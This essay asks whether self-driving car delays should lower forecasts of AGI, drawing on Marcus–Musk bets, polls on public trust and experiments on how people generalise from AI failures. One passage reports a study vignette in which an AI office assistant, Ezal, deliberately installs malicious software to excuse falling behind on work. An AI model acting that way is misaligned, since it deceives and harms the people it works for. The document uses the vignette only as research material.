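Gary Marcus cited the delays in self-driving cars as a reason to doubt Elon Musk's forecast for AGI. In the spring of 2022, Musk said on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus replied in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* that Musk had said in 2015 that self-driving cars were two years away, and had said much the same every year since. Marcus also doubted that AI would learn to handle unusual situations in time, and offered to bet $100,000 against Musk's forecast. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa and others raised the stake to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) brought up the lack of robotaxis again in a Fortune article, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*.

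This argument is sound as a judgment of a forecaster. Musk expected the job to take two years, but it has taken more than five times as long and is not finished. Stretching his seven-year AGI forecast by the same factor would put AGI in the late 2050s. But one man's mistakes about one product are very weak evidence of how fast AI in general is advancing. Distrusting Musk removes a reason to expect AGI by 2029 but is not a reason to expect it later. Musk's record did get worse. In 2024 he suggested that AI would soon be smarter than any one human, and Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, offered a much larger bet that this would not happen by the end of 2025. In October 2025, Karpathy said that even the best coding agents still seemed to him like schoolchildren who could pass PhD quizzes.

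The terms of the first bet undermine Brooks's argument. Marcus listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- follow a film and explain the characters' conflicts and motives
- answer questions about a novel reliably, including what it leaves unsaid
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who is not an expert
- turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

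Musk would win the bet if AI did at least three of Marcus's five tasks, and Marcus later added that a single system had to do all three. Only the cooking task requires a body, so a system that could neither cook nor drive could count as AGI under the bet, although Brooks's first premise rules this out. Because Brooks and Marcus meant different things by AGI, the delays in self-driving cars are much stronger evidence that Brooks's version is far away than that Marcus's is.

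Musk, whose robotaxis kept failing to appear, was also one of the best-known people warning about AI. He had told an audience at MIT in 2014 that it might be our biggest existential threat, and Wadhwa and Marcus worried that, given this warning, his forecast might cause panic. His record on robotaxis makes it reasonable to discount his dates, but much less reasonable to discount the danger itself, because the case that Bostrom and Russell made does not depend on his word. His motives for the two claims also differed. Optimism about robotaxis helped to sell Teslas and Tesla shares, while his 2014 warning had no such obvious benefit, though he later founded an AI company.

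### How much should late cars change a forecast?

Late cars can still be some evidence against AGI arriving soon, and Bayes' rule shows how much. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that in 2016 someone thought there was a 20% chance of AGI by 2035. If AGI was coming by then, AI was probably advancing quickly on most fronts, so the chance that robotaxis would miss their deadlines was only 50%. If AGI was not coming by then, the chance was 90%. Once the cars are late, the probability of AGI by 2035 becomes:

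(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.82 ≈ 12%

The result depends heavily on how closely driving and AGI are linked. In the table, the 20% starting probability and the 90% chance of late self-driving cars without AGI stay fixed, and only the chance of late cars if AGI is on its way changes.

| Link between driving and AGI | Chance of late cars if AGI is coming by 2035 | AGI by 2035, if cars are late | AGI by 2035, if cars are on time |
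|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 85% | 19% | 27% |
| Moderate | 50% | 12% | 56% |
| Very strong | 5% | 1% | 70% |

Brooks needed something like the bottom row. His premise that AGI cannot come before self-driving cars is too weak, because cars that missed a 2020 deadline could still have arrived during the 15 years before AGI. He also needed driving to come many years before AGI, which Moravec's paradox calls into question.

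With a moderate link, late cars lower the probability by eight points, but on-time cars would have raised it by 36. Delays are common in engineering, so one more is not very informative. The delay also surprised specialists less than it surprised newspaper readers. Christiano recalled that almost everyone he consulted in 2016 thought his even odds on self-driving cars were too optimistic, and that the three who worked on the cars thought the odds were crazy. After he lost the bet, he lowered his AI forecasts only slightly.

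A fall from 20% to 12% in the chance of AGI within two decades would matter a great deal to an investor deciding when to buy shares in an AI company. It would matter much less to someone deciding whether to prepare for possible extinction, because a 12% chance is still well worth preparing for.

### Which abilities came first

Sceptics still cited self-driving cars in 2025, with a better argument than Brooks's. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours and can then drive in an unfamiliar city. Tesla had years of recordings from a huge fleet and still could not sell a car that could drive itself everywhere. The sceptics argued that this much data should have been enough if deep learning were good at applying what it has learned to new situations. Karpathy expressed a similar doubt about language models on the podcast.

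A former senior safety adviser to the US road safety regulator had described the same weakness in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct lidar readings. The adviser argued that language models also work by statistical guessing and would struggle in the same way when the world did not match their training data. The adviser had no patience for claims that machines could already outsmart humans, but still concluded that governments should supervise AI more closely.

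Tesla's experience is an imperfect test of deep learning, because the software has to run on a small computer in the car. One reader of Christiano's post calculated that Tesla's chip used about 36 watts, which reduced the car's range by less than 1%. At the same efficiency, a chip ten times as powerful would reduce the range by about 6%, and one a hundred times as powerful would use most of the battery. Language models run in data centres and don't have this limit. A sceptic could answer that Tesla was free to fill the boot of a test car with computers and see what a larger network could do.

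The order in which AI has reached milestones is more informative. In 2022 a group of sceptics published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which listed achievements that they thought would take AI many years. Two were physical: Tesla's software had to make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, in all normal weather and between any two places in the United States, and a robot had to wash dishes and put them away without breaking any. Others included written tests and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By 2025 AI had met the mathematical and written milestones but neither of the physical ones.

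This order is evidence against using driving to measure progress in AI as a whole. It also changes the calculation. Suppose the chance of AI proving a famous conjecture by 2026 was 50% if AGI is coming by 2035 and 10% if it is not. The proof would then raise the probability of AGI by 2035 to about 41%, from the 12% that remained after accounting for the delays in self-driving cars. These numbers are invented too, but someone who lowered their forecast because of those delays should have raised it again because of the progress in mathematics.

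Moravec's paradox explains the order well. So does the sceptics' view that AI succeeds where examples are plentiful or a computer can check the answers, and does badly elsewhere. One way to tell them apart would be to have a general-purpose model, running on a fast enough computer, drive a car in a city that nobody had mapped or prepared for it. The sceptics would expect the model to fail.

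## Did the public lose faith in self-driving cars only, or in AI as a whole?

Brooks, Marcus and their opponents argued about what the delays in self-driving cars should have taught people about AI. Opinion polls are the main evidence of what people actually concluded. They are therefore also the main evidence on the first two steps of the causal story, which are that people came to expect less of self-driving cars and that the disappointment spread to AI in general. Pollsters asked about the cars every year but about AI in general only occasionally, and they mostly asked about fear or support, not about what people expected the technology to do.

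### Fear of riding

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, has surveyed American drivers about self-driving vehicles since 2016. The table shows how many said they would be afraid to ride in one.

| Survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, a few weeks after the Uber crash | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2020 | about 60% |
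| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fear of self-driving cars fell by 15 points during 2017, before the crash (Korosec, *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don’t Trust Self-Driving Cars*, 2018). It then rose by ten points in four months (Korosec, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, 2018). The crash therefore seems to have reversed two-thirds of the recent improvement, but fear did not reach a new high. Each survey covered about 1,000 adults, so the margin of error on the difference between two of them is roughly four points. The ten-point rise is very probably real, but the later fall to 71% (Automotive Fleet, *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2019) could be chance.

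The figures from 2020 onwards are hard to compare with the earlier ones because far more drivers were unsure. Only 4% were unsure in early 2017, according to Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017), and 7% in April 2018. In 2020, 28% told AAA they were unsure and 12% said they would trust the car, according to the AASHTO Journal, which leaves about 60% afraid. The unsure share reached 32% in 2021, as AlbanyCEO (2021) reported. AAA also changed its method that year, according to the website CarPro. If AAA made it easier to answer "unsure", the share who said they were afraid would fall even if nobody felt safer.

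The largest change since then was a 13-point jump in fear in 2023 (Automotive Fleet, 2023). Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, said AAA had not expected such a dramatic decline in trust. The jump came five years after the Uber crash, so the crash is unlikely to be the main cause. Fear hardly changed the next year (CollisionWeek, *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists*, 2024) and eased to 61% in 2025 (My Central Oregon).

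Pew Research Center also found widespread unease, both before the crash and long after it. In May 2017, 56% of Americans said they would not want to ride in a driverless car, according to *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident*. In February 2026, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one, as Bishop (2026) reported in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*. The two questions differ too much to show a trend. In the 2026 survey, 40% of the few who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be very or extremely comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of everyone else. Riding in one may reassure people, but confident people are also more likely to try it.

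The best source for the trend since 2019 is the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). The foundation surveyed about 2,000 people a year, using the same definitions each time and first showing them a video that explained the levels of automation. Drivers increasingly trusted level 2 systems, which help a human driver, to prevent crashes. Their trust in levels 4 and 5 declined, and so did their comfort with the idea of a fully automated taxi, even though Waymo showed in the same years that full automation could work in some cities.

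The researchers also had answers from 316 drivers who happened to take part both in 2019 or 2020 and in 2024 or 2025. Of those who had first said they would be most comfortable owning a level 5 car, 57% later chose a lower level, while 49% of those who had first chosen no automation later chose a higher one. Some of this movement, including the apparent disillusionment with level 5, would occur even if people answered partly at random, because anyone who starts at one end of a scale can only stay there or move toward the other end.

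### How long the shock lasted

Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed Americans about self-driving cars in January 2018 and again about two weeks after the Uber crash. The share who thought the cars were less safe than human drivers rose from 36% to 50%, according to Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018). A second crash also contributed to the rise. On 23 March a Tesla using its driver-assistance system hit a motorway barrier in California, killing its driver. By the second poll, 60% of adults had heard at least something about the Uber crash and 40% about the Tesla one.

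Some of the damage was brief. *Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) draws on 1,409 responses to an online survey about self-driving cars that ran from about two weeks before the crash until the end of April. People's general impression of the cars, trust in them and acceptance of them fell after the crash, then returned to their earlier levels within about a month. Perceived safety also fell but had not recovered when the survey ended. This may be why AAA still found widespread fear of the cars in 2019.

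Online comments followed a similar course. *YouTube AV 50K* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2018) used Google's language software to score comments under videos about self-driving cars from −1 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). Scores peaked in February 2018, fell sharply in March and then recovered. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of Twitter posts about self-driving technology that were negative rose from 14% in the 15 days before the crashes to 46% in the 15 days after.

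Both studies probably exaggerate the change in opinion. A post that only reports a death is likely to get a negative score, whatever its writer thinks of the technology, and people who comment on a crash are not a representative sample of the public. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the scoring software was imperfect.

Other researchers asked people directly whether the death in Arizona had changed their minds. In *Does non-motorists’ safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change*, 263 of 726 respondents (36%) said their opinion had become more negative, 442 (61%) reported no change, and 21 (3%) said it had become more positive. These answers depend on memory, and people often misremember what they used to think.

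A better study would have surveyed the same people before and after the crash and compared those who heard about it with those who did not. Nobody seems to have published one. The surveys taken before and after leave little doubt that opinion fell that spring, but they can't separate the effect of the Uber crash from that of the Tesla crash.

### Dangerous or overhyped?

Being afraid to ride in a self-driving car is different from thinking the technology is overhyped. A passenger may be afraid because the software makes mistakes, or may dislike giving up control even to a machine that works well. Only a loss of confidence in what the software can do fits the first link.

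In AAA's 2019 survey, 71% of drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, but 55% believed that most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029. AAA's fact sheet, *Automated Vehicle Survey* (2019), reports that among those who doubted this, 53% said people would not trust the cars, 52% said people would not want to give up driving, and only 34% said the technology would not be ready. Even if all the remaining 45% of drivers were doubters, only about 15% of the whole sample (0.45 × 0.34) said the technology would not be ready. A year after the crash, then, American drivers were still more optimistic than most engineers.

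Some people also dislike self-driving cars because they expect them to succeed. According to UC San Diego's *Americans Don’t Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*, researchers at the university analysed answers from 4,631 American adults and found widespread worry about lost driving and delivery jobs. Self-driving cars would have to work well to replace those drivers, so a poll that shows hostility to the cars may also reflect considerable confidence in them.

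For *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* (2019), Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and colleagues ran 15 online surveys between June 2014 and January 2019. They asked 18,970 people in 128 countries in what year most cars in their country would be able to drive fully automatically. In the surveys from 2014 to 2016, between 15% and 22% gave a date of 2020 or earlier, compared with only 3% to 5% in 2018.

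Much of that fall would have happened anyway, because 2020 was six years away in 2014 but little more than a year away by late 2018. By then, most cars on the road clearly did not drive themselves, and their owners would not replace them all in a year. The answers of people who took more than one of the surveys are a fairer measure. Of these people, 39% changed their answer to a later year and 35% to an earlier one, so the overall shift towards delay was slight.

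The median answer across all the surveys was 2030, ten years earlier than the median at a technical university where the researchers asked the same question. They concluded that the public had moderated its expectations but was still more optimistic than experts. The survey respondents were people paid to do small online tasks, so they don't represent any country's population. The last survey also ended before the 2019 and 2020 deadlines had passed, and expectations may have fallen further afterward.

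### A 2018 survey about much more powerful AI

The most detailed early survey of what Americans expected from AI came less than three months after the crash. For *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 adults through the polling company YouGov between 6 and 14 June 2018. They asked about high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human.

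The median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the same study, also combined the forecasts into a single curve, which reached 50% in 2026. That was too optimistic, since machines still can't do most physical work as well as people. But the forecast is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Uber crash had convinced the public that AI was a disappointment.

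Respondents also took the possible dangers seriously. Thirty-four percent expected high-level machine intelligence to do more harm than good, including 12% who expected an extremely bad outcome, possibly human extinction. Another 26% expected it to be good on balance or extremely good.

The survey is seriously limited as evidence about the crash because no earlier wave asked the same question, so nobody can tell whether 54% was a fall from, say, 65%. The closest baseline is a pilot that the researchers ran in July 2017, eight months before the crash. Its median forecast was a 44% chance of human-level AI by 2027, lower than the figure after the crash. But the pilot defined the technology differently and recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, rather than seeking a representative sample. The comparison gives no sign of a fall, but these differences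 could easily hide a moderate one.

The other limit is that people who have no idea how likely something is often answer 50%. The answers did vary, with a quarter of respondents giving 30% or less and a quarter giving 70% or more. But the 54% may be the number that the researchers filled in for people with no opinion. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Methodology*, they replaced "don't know" answers with the overall average when they calculated summary figures. The average forecast for 2028 was also 54%, while nearly all the other medians and quartiles were 30%, 50%, 70%, 88% or about 97%, as if people had chosen from a few broad bands. It is safer to read the result as "roughly even odds".

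Zhang and Dafoe also asked each respondent to rate five of 15 global risks. On average, respondents gave a 45% chance that AI would have harmful consequences on a global scale within ten years. That tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of the 15, well below natural disasters at 69%, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results*. AI's expected impact was second lowest, just above failing to address climate change.

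AI may well have ranked near the bottom before the crash too, because people had experienced storms and recessions but not dangerous AI. Its low ranking is therefore weak evidence that the cars had made AI seem less threatening. A 45% chance is also far from dismissive, given that the researchers defined a global risk as something that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population.

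In another part of the survey, respondents rated problems that governments and companies might have to manage. They gave a 62% chance that problems with autonomous vehicle safety would affect large numbers of Americans within ten years, and a 55% chance that failures of critical AI systems would. They also rated critical AI system failures the least important of the 13 problems. At least in the summer of 2018, people do not seem to have treated self-driving car crashes as a sign of larger AI disasters to come.

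### Attitudes to AI from 2017 to 2022

Polls on AI research and development allow a rough comparison of public opinion before and after the crash. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll, 51% of Americans supported AI research and 32% opposed it, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022). In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Both shares were lower because 28% of their respondents were neutral, but supporters led by 19 points in each poll. That lead should have shrunk if the crash had turned people against AI as a whole, though the difference in wording could have hidden a change.

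AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, also lists polls on what people expect AI to be able to do. In a 2018 poll by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, 52% thought it at least somewhat likely that robots would take over most human activities within 30 years, and 23% thought it not very likely. In another poll from about 2021, after the robotaxi deadlines had passed, 52% thought AI would probably become smarter than humans, and 51% thought humans wouldn't be able to control it. Neither poll measures change over time, but both count against the idea that failed promises about cars had persuaded most people that advanced AI was a fantasy.

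The pattern also appeared outside the United States. In July 2019, researchers from Google and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria. They deliberately left AI undefined, so people answered about whatever the term meant to them. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, reported a widespread belief that AI would have a significant effect on society. The most common view was that the effect could be good or bad, depending on what happened. Disappointment was not among the four most common feelings, which the paper's title summarises.

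Google sells AI, and the respondents came from online panels that did not represent the whole population, especially in Brazil, India and Nigeria. But Kelley and colleagues also cite a survey by the communications company Edelman from 2019, when robotaxi deadlines were already slipping. In that survey, nine out of ten Americans assumed that AI would be life-changing and transformational.

The most frequent measurements come from Jason Jones, a sociologist who surveyed Americans every week from 2020 to 2022 about whether they supported developing AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant indifference, the average never fell below 4 in 82 weeks, as Jones (2026) recalls in *Support for AI Development*. In mid-April 2022 it was 4.48, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.12 to 4.83. With an interval that wide, a single week's survey could miss a small change in support, but it would have clearly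 shown a collapse.

However, support for AI is a poor measure of how capable people expect it to become, as Jones's later data show. In a daily survey that began in April 2024, support seems to have risen until about April 2025 and then declined through May 2026, even though AI was improving rapidly. People can turn against a technology because it is becoming too capable. The steady support from 2020 to 2022 is therefore evidence against a broad loss of goodwill towards AI, but it is weaker evidence of what people thought AI would be able to do.

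### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers knew more about the cars' problems than the public did, so their forecasts are a useful comparison. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. The survey used a stricter definition than Zhang and Dafoe's, requiring machines to be better than all humans at all tasks. But Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the stricter definition explained the whole 35-year gap between researchers and the public, because their 2017 pilot had used another definition and people were still far more optimistic than the experts.

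Grace and colleagues repeated their survey in 2022 and 2023. The 50% date was about 2060 in 2022, almost the same as in 2016, although the Uber crash and most of the missed robotaxi deadlines came in between. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the date moved up to 2047. The respondents were not the same each time, but the results show no sign that the trouble with cars made the field as a whole push back its forecasts for this milestone.

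Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation, with a different result. The date respondents gave a 50% chance moved from the late 2130s in the 2016 survey to 2164 in the 2022 survey, then to 2116 in 2023. Disappointment with robots and cars may have contributed to the first change. But doing every task and doing every occupation should be nearly the same achievement, so the huge gap between the dates for tasks and the dates for occupations suggests that neither set is very reliable.

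In 2016 the same researchers expected AI to be better than people at driving a lorry by 2027. Aurora's driverless lorries work only on selected long-haul routes, so the forecast will probably be only partly right. More importantly, the researchers expected lorry driving to come 34 years before high-level machine intelligence, so they could accept a delay of several years in driving without changing the later date.

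### What the polls imply for the first two links

The evidence partly supports the first link. Americans trusted self-driving cars less after the crash, and their trust in full automation declined further between 2019 and 2025. The evidence that they came to expect less of the technology is weaker. In the online surveys up to January 2019, predicted dates moved slightly later, and a majority of American drivers still expected most cars to drive themselves within ten years.

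There is little evidence that disappointment with self-driving cars spread to AI as a whole. The polls from 2018 to 2022 show no sign of a general loss of faith in what AI could become, and several results suggest the opposite. A large effect is therefore unlikely, at least among the general public in the United States.

A smaller effect could still have gone unnoticed. In the same years, computers kept winning at games and phone assistants kept spreading, so expectations of AI might have risen faster if the cars had arrived on time. Polls can't measure what people would have believed in that case. To test for the effect directly, researchers would have to show an AI failure to one group but not another, then ask both groups about a different kind of AI.

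## Do people generalise from one AI failure, and do nearer forecasts worry them more?

Several experiments come closer than the opinion polls to testing how disappointment might spread from cars to AI in general. Participants learned that one algorithm had failed and then judged a different one. Another experiment gave people different dates for the arrival of very powerful AI and measured how much they worried. This is relevant to the third link, from lower expectations of AI to disbelief in the warnings.

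### From one algorithm to another

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2022) report 13 studies with a total of 3,724 participants. They preregistered their plans and hypotheses for every study. In the first, 205 people read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state of Arkansas had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get the same kind of calculation wrong in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

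The gap was again about half a point in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans and among 202 people with a background in technology. That is about 0.35 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If one person who had read about the algorithm and one who had not were picked at random, the first would expect more failure about 60% of the time. The effect is reliable but usually moderate. It was between about 0.3 and 0.65 standard deviations in most of the later studies, and reached 0.99 in one about preventing child abuse.

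Longoni and colleagues think people generalise more from an AI's failure than from a person's because they see AI systems as much more alike than people are. Social psychologists have long known that people see less variety in groups they don't belong to, and few people see algorithms as part of their own group. In a study of 502 people, participants rated algorithms 5.60 out of 7 for similarity to one another and people 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failure. But participants rated similarity after judging the second algorithm, so some may have been justifying their earlier answer.

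A later study provides better evidence because it varied how similar the algorithms seemed. Some of its 403 participants read that states hire different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. These participants gave the second algorithm an average rating of 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those who did not read this, and their rating was no longer significantly higher than the one for a person. The wording nearly gave participants the answer. Still, if people simply expected any algorithm to do worse than a person, the gap between the algorithm's rating and the person's should have remained.

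Human oversight also removed the effect. When the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision, expected failure dropped from 5.39 to 4.30. The effect was stronger among people who were uncomfortable with new technology, but scores on a 16-question AI knowledge test made no difference.

One of the smaller studies compared three versions of the same scandal, attributed to an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants expected another algorithm to fail (5.14) more than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). If people react to car crashes the same way, those who blamed Uber's software for the crash would have been more ready to distrust Waymo's software than those who blamed Uber's management. The official findings about management came out 20 months after the crash, so early readers had less reason to blame the company.

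These studies have two limits as evidence about cars and superintelligence. None of them included a group that read about no failure, so they show that people expect more failure from a second algorithm than from a second person, but not how much the first failure changed anyone's mind. The second algorithm also did the same or nearly the same job as the first, and two benefits calculators have much more in common than a self-driving car and a superintelligence.

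*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether people generalise from one AI to AIs in general, although it asked about morality instead of competence. In one experiment, 684 people read about an office assistant called Ezal, who was either a human or an AI. Ezal either deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with work, or installed ordinary software. The bad behaviour made people think worse of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but not of humans in general when Ezal was a human. An earlier experiment with 720 people asked only about chatbot assistants or human assistants as a group, and found no significant difference between the two.

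Manoli and colleagues' result is some evidence against the idea that self-driving failures made warnings about superintelligence less credible. Someone who decides after a crash that AIs in general are likely to do harm has more reason to believe such a warning. The parallel is loose, because Ezal meant to cause trouble and Uber's software had no intentions. But the result shows that one AI's failure can make people more afraid of other AIs, as well as lower their expectations of them.

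### When the failed task looks easy

Self-driving cars did not fail at something obscure. Most adults can drive, and Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer a model of why failures at easy tasks might be especially damaging. They call the underlying habit human projection, and it works as follows:

1. People assume that an AI has a single level of ability in a field, such as mathematics.
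2. They assume that its chance of success rises with its ability and falls with the difficulty of the task.
3. They treat failure at an easy task as strong evidence of low ability, because an able person would hardly ever fail at it. Success at a hard task is strong evidence of high ability.
4. They judge how difficult a task is for the AI partly by how difficult it is for people.

The first three assumptions describe people fairly well, and designers of standardised tests rely on similar ones. The fourth is where mistakes come in. Dreyfuss and Raux write it as a weighted average:

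perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here λ is the degree of projection. At 0 people judge the AI on its own terms, and at 1 they treat it exactly like a person.

Invented numbers can show how much the third step matters. Suppose an observer thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one passes 99% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while a weak one passes 80% and 10%. The last column gives the observer's updated belief after a single result, calculated with Bayes' rule.

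| Result | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Belief that the AI is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy task | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Fails a hard task | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| Passes an easy task | 99% | 80% | 55% |
| Passes a hard task | 50% | 10% | 83% |

One failure at an easy task is almost enough to decide the question for this observer. But if tasks that people find easy are no easier for the AI, failures at easy and hard tasks should count equally, and the drop to 5% is a mistake.

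To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The version of ChatGPT available in August 2023 answered 82% of the questions correctly, and it did about as well on the questions people found hard as on the ones they found easy.

They then paid participants for accurate predictions, asking 911 to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Participants expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right but only 65% of the hardest. The predicted chance that ChatGPT would get a question right fell by about a third of a percentage point for every extra percentage point of people who got it wrong. That was half as steep as the slope for human test-takers, which suggests that participants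 partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or simply had more confidence in a computer's mathematics.

Each participant then saw whether ChatGPT had got one other question right or wrong and could revise a prediction. As the model implies, confidence fell further after a failure on an easy question than after a failure on a hard one. But the regression results imply that this difference was only about five percentage points for the questions used, whereas the effects of successes on easy and hard questions differed by about 13 points.

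In another experiment, which gave people longer to learn, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either an AI or a person and saw each result. The AI did better than people on hard problems but worse on easy ones, so the best final choice was to use it only for the hard ones. Of 59 participants who dealt with a humanlike AI called Morgan, 34% ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% of 58 who were shown the same AI as a "black box" without human features. People apparently judge an AI more like a person when it seems more like one. Here that projection led them to expect too much of the AI, so projection does not always produce disappointment.

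The field test used Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey chooses from answers that people have checked, so its mistakes are usually sound advice on the wrong topic. Dreyfuss and Raux recruited 905 people who had, were expecting or hoped to have a child, and showed them five real exchanges, three with helpful answers followed by two with useless ones. One group saw mistakes that a person might make, such as answering a question about the best brand of car seat with advice on where to install one. The other group saw stranger mistakes, such as answering the same question with advice on baby food.

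Other parents had rated the strange and plausible mistakes as equally useless, yet the strange ones reduced participants' estimate of the chatbot Dewey's accuracy by 80% more. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of articles. Dewey was chosen by 49% of those who had seen plausible mistakes and 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Within three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about six) had used the chatbot. Because these numbers are so small, the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

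Most users know very little about how an AI works, so starting from what they know about people may be a sensible way to learn quickly. Dreyfuss and Raux do not call this projection an error.

### Applying the model to driving

Applying Dreyfuss and Raux's model to driving is an inference, because they did not study cars. A human driver who failed to notice a woman pushing a bicycle across a lit road would seem incompetent or distracted. People who judged Uber's software by the same standard would conclude that it was very poor, and perhaps that AI in general was too. That conclusion is unsafe given Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception can be harder for machines than tasks few people can do.

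The model also implies that the early news coverage mattered. Tempe's police chief first said the collision would have been hard for anyone to avoid, so the software seemed to have failed at a hard task. After experts and investigators contradicted him, it seemed to have failed at an easy one. If people were projecting, those who heard only the first account should have lost less confidence in the software.

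The closest experiments to the Uber case are the three in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), in which participants watched an AI try to highlight everybody near a railway track and then rated its performance. Missing someone lowered the ratings by about 30 points even when the person was barely visible, and by about 12 more when a human would have spotted the person easily. Participants rated only that system, so the experiments do not show whether a miss also lowered their opinion of other AI.

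Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found no clear evidence that errors on easy tasks put people off an AI tool more than errors on hard ones, though they had expected a strong effect. They showed 577 American adults a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants saw it make one, three or five errors in ten attempts, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They could then bid real money for a chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

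Errors on easy diagrams did lower participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them slightly more than errors on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues also found that five easy errors led to lower bids than five hard ones among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. This analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. But many more people may have had little contact with AI in 2018, so the experiment might have turned out differently then.

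People might react strongly to an AI's failure at an easy task without changing their expectations of AI in other fields. Dreyfuss and Raux cite research by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in which people generalised a language model's performance from mathematics to physics but not from mathematics to literature. Driving seems at least as far from scientific research as mathematics is from literature. However, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they are not. It is therefore unclear how much a failure at driving would lower people's estimate of AI's ability to do research or improve its own design, the abilities that matter most in superintelligence warnings.

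Projection may even have raised expectations of AI overall. While self-driving cars were disappointing people, computers were winning at Go, a game few people can play well. In the mathematics experiment, the difficulty of a question affected people's reaction to a success about twice as much as their reaction to a failure. If that holds more widely, a victory over a Go champion could have improved AI's reputation more than a car's mistake damaged it. That would fit the polls from 2018 to 2022, which show no general loss of faith in AI.

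### Nearer dates and worry

The third link assumes that people take the dangers of powerful AI more seriously if they expect it sooner, and less seriously if they come to expect it later. The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Anil Menon tested a similar assumption in March 2024. Zhang had run the 2018 survey with Allan Dafoe.

Researchers randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected transformative AI to threaten a wide range of jobs, from software engineering to nursing. These forecasts differed only in their date, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no forecast. All participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and reported how worried they were and which policies they supported.

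Forecasts with nearer dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three forecasts did increase concern about unemployment caused by technology, but they did not change people's views on policy.

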